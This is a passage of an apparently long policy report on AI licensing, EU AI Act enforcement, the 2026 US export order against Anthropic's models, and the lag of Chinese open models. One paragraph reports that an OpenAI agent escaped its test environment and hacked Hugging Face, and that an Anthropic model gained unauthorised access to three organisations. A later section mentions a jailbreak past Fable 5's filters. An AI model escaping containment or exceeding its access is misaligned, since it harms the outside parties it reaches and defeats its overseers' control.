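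The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended this affiliates rule for a year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will apply again unless the bureau acts. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China.

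The affiliates rule would not cover Tern, which is not on any of these lists, but legislators could use a similar ownership test in an AI licensing law. Officials can check a 50 percent stake fairly easily, but a developer might keep 49 percent of a foreign company and still control it through contracts or board seats. California's control test could cover that arrangement, although the state would have to prove who controlled the company.

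## EU obligations and the choice to comply or withhold

A developer must decide whether to sell in the European Union and take on the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, wherever it has its headquarters or trains its models. Under the Act, a provider can launch a model without asking permission, so companies' responses to the Act may understate how they would respond to a licensing requirement.

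### What the Act asks of a provider

A provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and give it to officials on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative. Providers of free, open-source models with published weights are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from informing companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

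Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the law firm WSGR. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the Commission says the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

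The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models launched on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Much of this adds little burden for a leading developer, which already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and guards its weights for its own reasons. The training summary is riskier to publish, since it could help rivals or give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, and many providers have been slow to release one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, criticizes Google for covering a whole family of models in one document despite significant differences in how it trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family.

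### Copyright when the training took place elsewhere

Getty had to drop its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain. The AI Act is meant to prevent this outcome. Recital 106 states that any provider placing a GPAI model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated aim is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

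EU law lets companies copy works for commercial data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. So if Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris, its policy must say how it finds and respects those notices.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own. The binding article requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and Tern could argue that Union copyright law doesn't cover copying in Texas, so there is nothing to comply with. The Commission could answer that this reading would leave the duty with almost no effect, because companies train nearly all frontier models outside the EU. Lawyers disagree about which reading is right. Even on the Commission's reading, a photographer could not use the recital to sue Tern for infringement. Only the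 Commission could act, by fining Tern or demanding changes.

OpenAI objected to a similar idea in Britain, yet it sells its models in the EU.

### Powers and penalties since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the GPAI duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

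WSGR reports that the office prefers to discuss its concerns with a provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers. If it does seek a fine, it must follow procedural rules in force since 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), which cover how a company can see the case file and respond to preliminary findings. A contested fine would probably take many months.

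Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the training summary or ignored informal questions about copyright received formal questions on the subject. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

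Two testing accidents have raised a harder question about the Act's reach. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both developers. According to Constantin's summary of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the developers had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

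Lawyers quoted in the coverage say the Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not "testing in real world conditions". It defines that phrase as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes and attacks a real company fits that definition poorly, even though it is acting in the real world. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues, like Pistillo, that the Act can cover a model its developer never released. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a company could sell in Europe, cause a serious accident while testing its next model, and have to explain little to the AI Office.

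The Commission has begun to publicly mention its strongest power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could do so "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. In late November Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December there were no public reports of a fine or a forced withdrawal.

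### A provider's choices

Suppose Tern has finished a new model and already sells older ones in Europe. It can choose among several ways of launching.

| Choice | What makes it attractive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant model worldwide | Tern writes the documents and runs the tests once | European limits on training data affect customers everywhere |
| A separate European version | Customers elsewhere keep features that European law restricts | Tern must maintain two versions, and the European one still carries all the duties |
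| A later European launch | Tern can earn money elsewhere while its lawyers finish | Rivals may win European customers first |
| No European launch | Tern avoids the duties for that model | Tern loses the European revenue from it |

The GPAI duties mostly favour a single model, because a separate European version would need the same safety tests and documents. A separate version makes more sense when the rules govern how a product handles users' personal data.

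Tern's choice also depends on how much the model earns. Tern gets $450 million of its $3 billion in annual revenue from the EU. If compliance costs $15 million a year, Tern would lose far more revenue by leaving than it would save. A ten-week delay would put at most about $87 million of revenue at risk, and probably far less, because most European customers would keep paying for the older models.

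The maximum fine is $90 million, a fifth of Tern's yearly European revenue. If Tern's profit margin is 20%, one such fine would equal its European profit for a year. Tern might still stay in Europe, since fines are uncertain and the maximum is rare. A forced withdrawal would worry it more, because it would lose the revenue and have to explain to customers why their software had stopped working.

A company that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing in Europe faces a different calculation. Some providers may also find it cheaper to stay on the market and comply badly, as those without training summaries did for a year. The AI Office's first requests were partly an attempt to discourage this.

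### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers meet the Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all GPAI providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate it another way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

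Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories by August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

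Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's practice of publishing weights may also have made the code less appealing, since a developer can't easily monitor people who run a downloaded model. The code allows for this to some extent. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the code encourages such developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

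Meta refused to sign the code but stayed in Europe, where it had launched its AI assistant a few months earlier. Signing the code is also weak evidence of how well a company complies.

A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories. News reports sometimes call both codes "the code of practice", so readers can easily mistake the labelling code's signatories for companies that have accepted the safety commitments.

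### Meta's licence terms

Meta has also withheld models in the EU. Its terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, give no rights to the multimodal models to individuals living there or companies with their principal place of business there. This excluded the whole family, because all the Llama 4 models are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. Meta had applied the same restriction to the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 in September 2024.

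Llama 4's terms bar a Berlin start-up from building a chatbot on the model, but let people in Berlin use a finished one built by a Californian company. That company might have to meet the AI Act's obligations itself, because Meta kept the model out of the EU.

The AI Act probably does not explain these terms. Its duties for general-purpose AI models did not apply until August 2025, and Meta has until August 2027 to meet them for models released before then. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. The following month Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable. Meta may also have had the AI Act in mind, but data protection was the more immediate dispute.

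### The GovAI study of 375 releases

The best evidence on withholding comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

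Those shares amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, which together roughly match the 68 cases that GovAI analyses. GovAI therefore seems to count a model twice if its developer delayed it in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

Minor variants count as much as flagship models in the 11 percent figure, so it doesn't measure how much capability Europeans missed. GovAI also checked access to whichever model ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. British users never had to wait for the top model. EU users waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, though developers in the EU could build applications with it from the first day.

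The researchers read public sources and judged the most likely cause of each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, while allowing that other causes could have contributed. In nine cases, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three cases were in neither group.

Public sources are a weak basis for some of these judgments. Companies often don't say why they delayed a launch, and those that do may blame a regulator rather than admit that the product wasn't ready. Accepting such an explanation would make regulation look more important than it was. The study could also understate the effect of regulation by missing cases such as a company that launches everywhere on the same day but removes a feature worldwide to comply with European rules.

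Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the difference between 11 and 7 percent probably arose because EU regulators enforced more aggressively and took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Companies held back products even though data protection law doesn't require a licence to launch one. An unclear rule can make a developer wait much as a licence would, and regulators can shorten the delay by answering questions quickly, without any change in the law.

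The delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The companies may have hired more compliance staff and found more reason to sell everywhere, or regulators may have settled the main questions about data protection.

### Was the AI Act a cause?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection, caused delays. Figueiredo (2026) reported this accurately in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (the GDPR is the EU's data protection regulation). Euronews (2026), reporting on the study, claimed that data protection rules were stalling AI adoption, which the study did not measure. Euronews also listed the AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for delays. This doesn't contradict GovAI's finding, because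 a company can cite a law that was not the main cause.

Lists of delayed products can mislead in the same way. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as held back by European law. Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms that would apply to Apple even if the AI Act didn't exist. Sora reached the EU at the end of February 2025, less than three months after its first launch.

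The study was a fairly weak test of the AI Act. The GPAI duties applied only in the last ten months it covered, and nobody could be fined for breaching them because enforcement didn't begin until August 2026, after the study was published in late June. The absence of public delays in early 2026 suggests that companies didn't see the duties themselves as a reason to stay away, but they may have taken the duties less seriously without a penalty.

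### Releases since enforcement began

There is no clear case since August 2026 of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the AI Act. However, only four months have passed, and a company can postpone a launch without announcing it. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. This delay has explanations other than EU obligations. Anthropic had not offered the model to the general public anywhere because it could carry out cyberattacks, and the American order of June 2026 that temporarily cut foreign nationals off from the model may also have contributed.

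The other is OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, says the model didn't reach Europe at all. Its evidence is that OpenAI offered no European data residency, an option that keeps a customer's data in the region. A bank in Frankfurt might refuse to use the model without that option, but the lack of it didn't bar Europeans from using the model. Most paying subscribers had to wait because OpenAI gave early access to businesses and security partners.

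In 2026, American security policy may have been a larger obstacle than European regulation to making frontier models available in Europe. GovAI points to models that developers released only to trusted organisations and to the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Weakening the AI Act to attract models would not have prevented either.

### Companies that cite the Act

Supporters of the Act point to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's finding that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, describes the finding as a sign that the EU is starting to set a global standard.

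The 47 percent represents only about 96 companies outside the EU. Of the 2,973 companies in the sample, 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those, or about 205, mentioned the Act. American companies made up 35 percent of the foreign ones that did, or about 34. The 47 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the whole sample were foreign. If three quarters were, European companies would be more likely to cite the Act than foreign ones, as one would expect.

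Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but companies that sell AI in the EU must. Microsoft, for example, may cite the Act only because it wants to keep its European customers, and the citation is not evidence of how it treats customers in Brazil.

A company may also cite the Act to reassure investors before it has changed anything. In the foundation's own data, only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the review. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Many of these practices concern high-risk uses such as hiring, for which the EU has postponed the main rules until December 2027.

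Most companies in the sample use AI rather than build frontier models, so their disclosures are weak evidence of whether a developer would withhold a model. The training summaries are better evidence of developers' compliance, because the Act requires them and anyone can check whether a company has published one.

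## What companies did when strict rules were threatened or imposed

AI companies have warned several governments that strict rules would make them leave. Comparing these warnings with what the companies did next is only a rough test of the relocation argument, because companies make the warnings while lobbying, and lawmakers often change or drop a rule before a company has to decide whether to leave.

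### Altman and the EU AI Act

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company could stop operating in the EU: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected to a draft of the AI Act that might have classified ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk" and imposed safety requirements that OpenAI thought it might be technically unable to meet.

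Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", as DW (2023) reported. He had already told Reuters that the draft was expected to "get pulled back". The final Act set separate duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI signed the code of practice for these models in 2025. The threat may have been a bluff or may have helped to change the law.

Even if OpenAI had carried out the threat, it would have withheld its products from Europeans while its researchers and training runs stayed in the United States. Altman was also not objecting to licensing. Eight days earlier, he had asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke their licences.

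### OpenAI's letter on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols, which the state's attorney general could enforce. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, predicted the bill would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He did not say OpenAI would do either.

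In his letter, Kwon argued mainly for federal rules over state ones. He wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. A developer could not avoid federal rules by moving to Texas, so the letter is weak evidence that a national licence would drive companies abroad.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would have covered any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Incorporating elsewhere would therefore have achieved little. A company could have avoided the rules by withholding its models from California, but it would have lost its customers there. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company had to choose between complying and withdrawing.

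### Reports that OpenAI might leave California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that they feared the state would block OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, on which $19 billion of investment depended. The discussions had nothing to do with AI safety rules. OpenAI replied that it was proud to be Californian and had "no plans to leave", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

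Leaving California might not have freed OpenAI from the state's oversight. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent did both. Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the restructuring plan.

In October, OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep its nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put those of its new for-profit company there too. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the conversion. OpenAI's promise to stay is limited, because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and the company can move a headquarters after giving 21 days' notice. OpenAI can also train its models anywhere. Still, the agreement shows that an official whose approval a company needs can bargain for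 the company to stay.

### After the state laws passed

OpenAI made that promise four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco and launched new frontier models later that year. By the summer, Newsom's office was promoting a partnership with Anthropic that gave state agencies and local governments half-price access to Claude models, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

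This is weak evidence about licensing, because SB 53 lets a developer release a model without prior approval. A company also could not be sure that moving to Texas would free it from the law. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until January 2027, so a company planning to shift new data centres or hiring away from these states would hardly have had time.

| Rule | Warning | Outcome | What else could explain it |
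|---|---|---|---|
| Draft EU AI Act, 2023 | OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply | OpenAI stayed | Lawmakers changed the draft |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state | Newsom vetoed the bill | The warning was never tested |
| California's review of OpenAI's conversion, 2025 | Executives reportedly discussed leaving; OpenAI denied any plan | OpenAI stayed and promised to keep its headquarters there | Bonta agreed not to object |
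| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | OpenAI had said state laws would help Chinese rivals | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed and kept launching models | The duties are light, and moving might not end them |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | The same warning about state laws | Neither law is in effect yet | It is too early to tell |

Meta warned in 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, and it did. But withholding a model costs far less than moving a company, and Meta can reverse the decision by changing a few lines of a licence.

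### The June 2026 order

None of these rules stopped a frontier developer from selling a finished model. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from selling one.

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in dispute. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

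Anthropic had also built a model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and had limited access to selected organisations. In June it publicly released Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters to prevent misuse. Within days officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way round some of the filters. Rozenshtein writes that the tip reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and the company refused.

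On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to apply for a licence before transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

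Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. Some news reports wrongly said that only users outside the United States lost access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military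 intelligence* (2026). The government had some basis for concern. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in one case the jailbroken model showed how to exploit a flaw it had found.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

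In return, according to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to search its systems for weaknesses, report misuse of its models to officials, and plan later launches with them. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

### The legal basis and the court challenge

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

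Commerce's earlier "is informed" letters typically dealt with sales to particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented. The letter relied on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which is an odd basis for stopping a Canadian in Ohio from using a chatbot.

Lawyers also doubted that using the models counted as exporting them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* points out that export controls are written for items that move from one country to another, whereas these models typically stay on American servers and users reach them over a network. BIS had not treated such use as an export before the letter. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

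It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item. Rozenshtein suggests the government could argue that if a model's answers help someone build tools for cyberattacks, the answers themselves might be controlled technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

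Anthropic complied and negotiated, and one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, while the suit was still pending. The withdrawal restored Legion's access but left open whether Commerce could issue a similar order again.

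### Austria's invitation

Opponents of licensing predict that other countries will try to attract developers whose own governments restrict them. On 28 June Austria released a letter in which its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic. Pröll offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*.

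Pröll did not say whether this meant a subsidiary, a European shareholding or a new headquarters, and conceded that people would doubt it could be done. Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesperson for Germany's Social Democrats, had proposed something similar in March, during the Pentagon dispute. DW reported that he wrote to Chancellor Merz and the president of the European Commission, proposing that they offer to bring Anthropic to Europe.

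The Commission had objected to the American order. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). But the office of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner Pröll wrote to, had not publicly responded to his idea by 15 June, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* described the initiative as unrealistic and the Commission as unlikely to act.

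Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters either. On 14 July Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, appeared before a committee of the European Parliament. He said the company would keep working with the US government on a lasting framework, and welcomed its cooperation with the EU's AI Office. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, and that one member told Politico the company evidently "doesn't care about Europe". Anthropic announced no move of its headquarters, staff or training to the EU. Lutnick had removed the immediate reason for the invitation by withdrawing the order two days after Austria published the letter.

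The EU was also an unusual destination for a company fleeing regulation, because it was about to start enforcing its AI Act, which had no American federal equivalent. Pröll was offering rules that a company could read in advance, which some developers might value more than light rules.

### An informal licensing regime?

The United States had ruled out licensing on paper ten days before Lutnick's letter. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release, and stated that nothing in the section on testing authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

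Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and co-authored the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models, thought the executive order had created a "de facto licensing regime" anyway. Four days after the export order, he told developers in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that "in practice, you do need an explicit green light from the government now". He contrasted this with drug approval, where the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug only on grounds set out in law, must explain itself in writing and faces appeals. Anthropic received a letter that did not specify the government's concerns. Ball wanted Congress to replace this arrangement with a law constraining the government as well as the developers.

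Others reached the same view. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down for everyone. After the order ended, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) still called the American system "essentially a licensing regime". OpenAI's conduct supports this view. On 26 June it limited the launch of its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

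The comparison with a licence is imperfect because Commerce acted after Fable's release, and no rule required Anthropic to seek approval beforehand. But a company that has seen officials remove a rival's product within hours will probably ask for approval before launching its own.

If Ball is right, the relocation argument wrongly compares a future licensing law with freedom to release, when developers may already need approval from officials who have published neither criteria nor deadlines. Even a strict statute could make the United States more attractive to developers if it supplied both. Some executives seemed to agree. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which leaders of frontier companies called the improvised controls more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and asked for formal rules. But they were speaking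 during the dispute, and might like a particular licensing bill much less.

Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), also explained why such controls hurt developers. They earn back the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay noticeably reduces the return. The largest data centres also make financial sense only if they can serve customers worldwide. A ban on foreign users is therefore worse for a developer than an equally long delay in one small market, and a lasting ban would be a serious reason to want to leave.

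### How much the June order proves

Anthropic faced a harsher restriction than any developer had faced under SB 53 or the EU AI Act, and it had at least a vague invitation from abroad. It complied within hours, then negotiated and accepted new conditions. This is evidence against the view that frontier developers would leave at the first sign of a licence.

But 18 days is too short for a company to do much about moving. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the first evening and expected to get its models back. It had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle quickly. A permanent ban on foreign customers might have led its directors to consider options that the short interruption did not.

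The order also restricted who could use two finished models and did not require permission for a training run, so moving the next run to Abu Dhabi would not have restored access to Fable. The order did affect research, because Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos for two weeks. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cites estimates of how much Mythos had sped up the company's own work, from about 1.5 times to 4 times, the higher figure being an informal guess by employees. Anthropic could still use an older model, so it probably lost less than the full speedup.

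Most importantly, Anthropic could not simply have taken the two models to Vienna. Lutnick's letter required a licence to send them to a European subsidiary, and the administration had other legal powers over a departing company. Anthropic's decision to stay therefore can't show whether it preferred to stay or had no way out. This matters less for an American licensing law, because the same government would hold the same powers. A British or French government that imposed a licence could not count on them, so the June case provides almost no evidence of what developers there would do.

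Employees can leave a country more easily than companies can. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Researchers take months or years to make such decisions, but Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos after 14 days.

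## Whether Chinese developers gain when licensing slows others

Chinese developers could benefit from an American licensing law even if no American company, researcher or chip left the country. If American developers had to wait for a permit before each release, Chinese developers would keep working while they waited, and their next models would arrive closer behind the American ones. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and a customer who has built a product on a downloaded model may see little reason to switch back to an American one. American developers would then earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next.

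A licence that covered every model sold in the United States wouldn't stop companies in Brazil or Indonesia from using Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones so far.

Delaying a model might also do little to improve safety if a Chinese developer soon publishes one with the same dangerous abilities. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a think-tank article that warns against losing ground to China, reports that within weeks of Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, two security firms got comparable results on the same code by running several older open models together.

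### How far behind Chinese models are

Most researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, so the comparison reasonably approximates the gap between the two countries. It covers only public models, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag as the number of days from when a closed model on sale first matched its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so by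 then open models were 93 days behind.

The gap is a little larger on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, with a difference in scores about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

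The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the long attack. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Its December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held.

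The gap looks much larger when measured in scores instead of dates. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The two measures are compatible because American models had improved unusually fast that spring, so a model a few months behind could score less than half as well.

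The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

The gap in computing power is far wider than any of these. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. The estimate combines Epoch AI's usual satellite method with company disclosures and data on the supply of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI puts the site at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, though it would be nearer 5 percent of Colossus 2's current 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

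### What a delay does to a six-month lead

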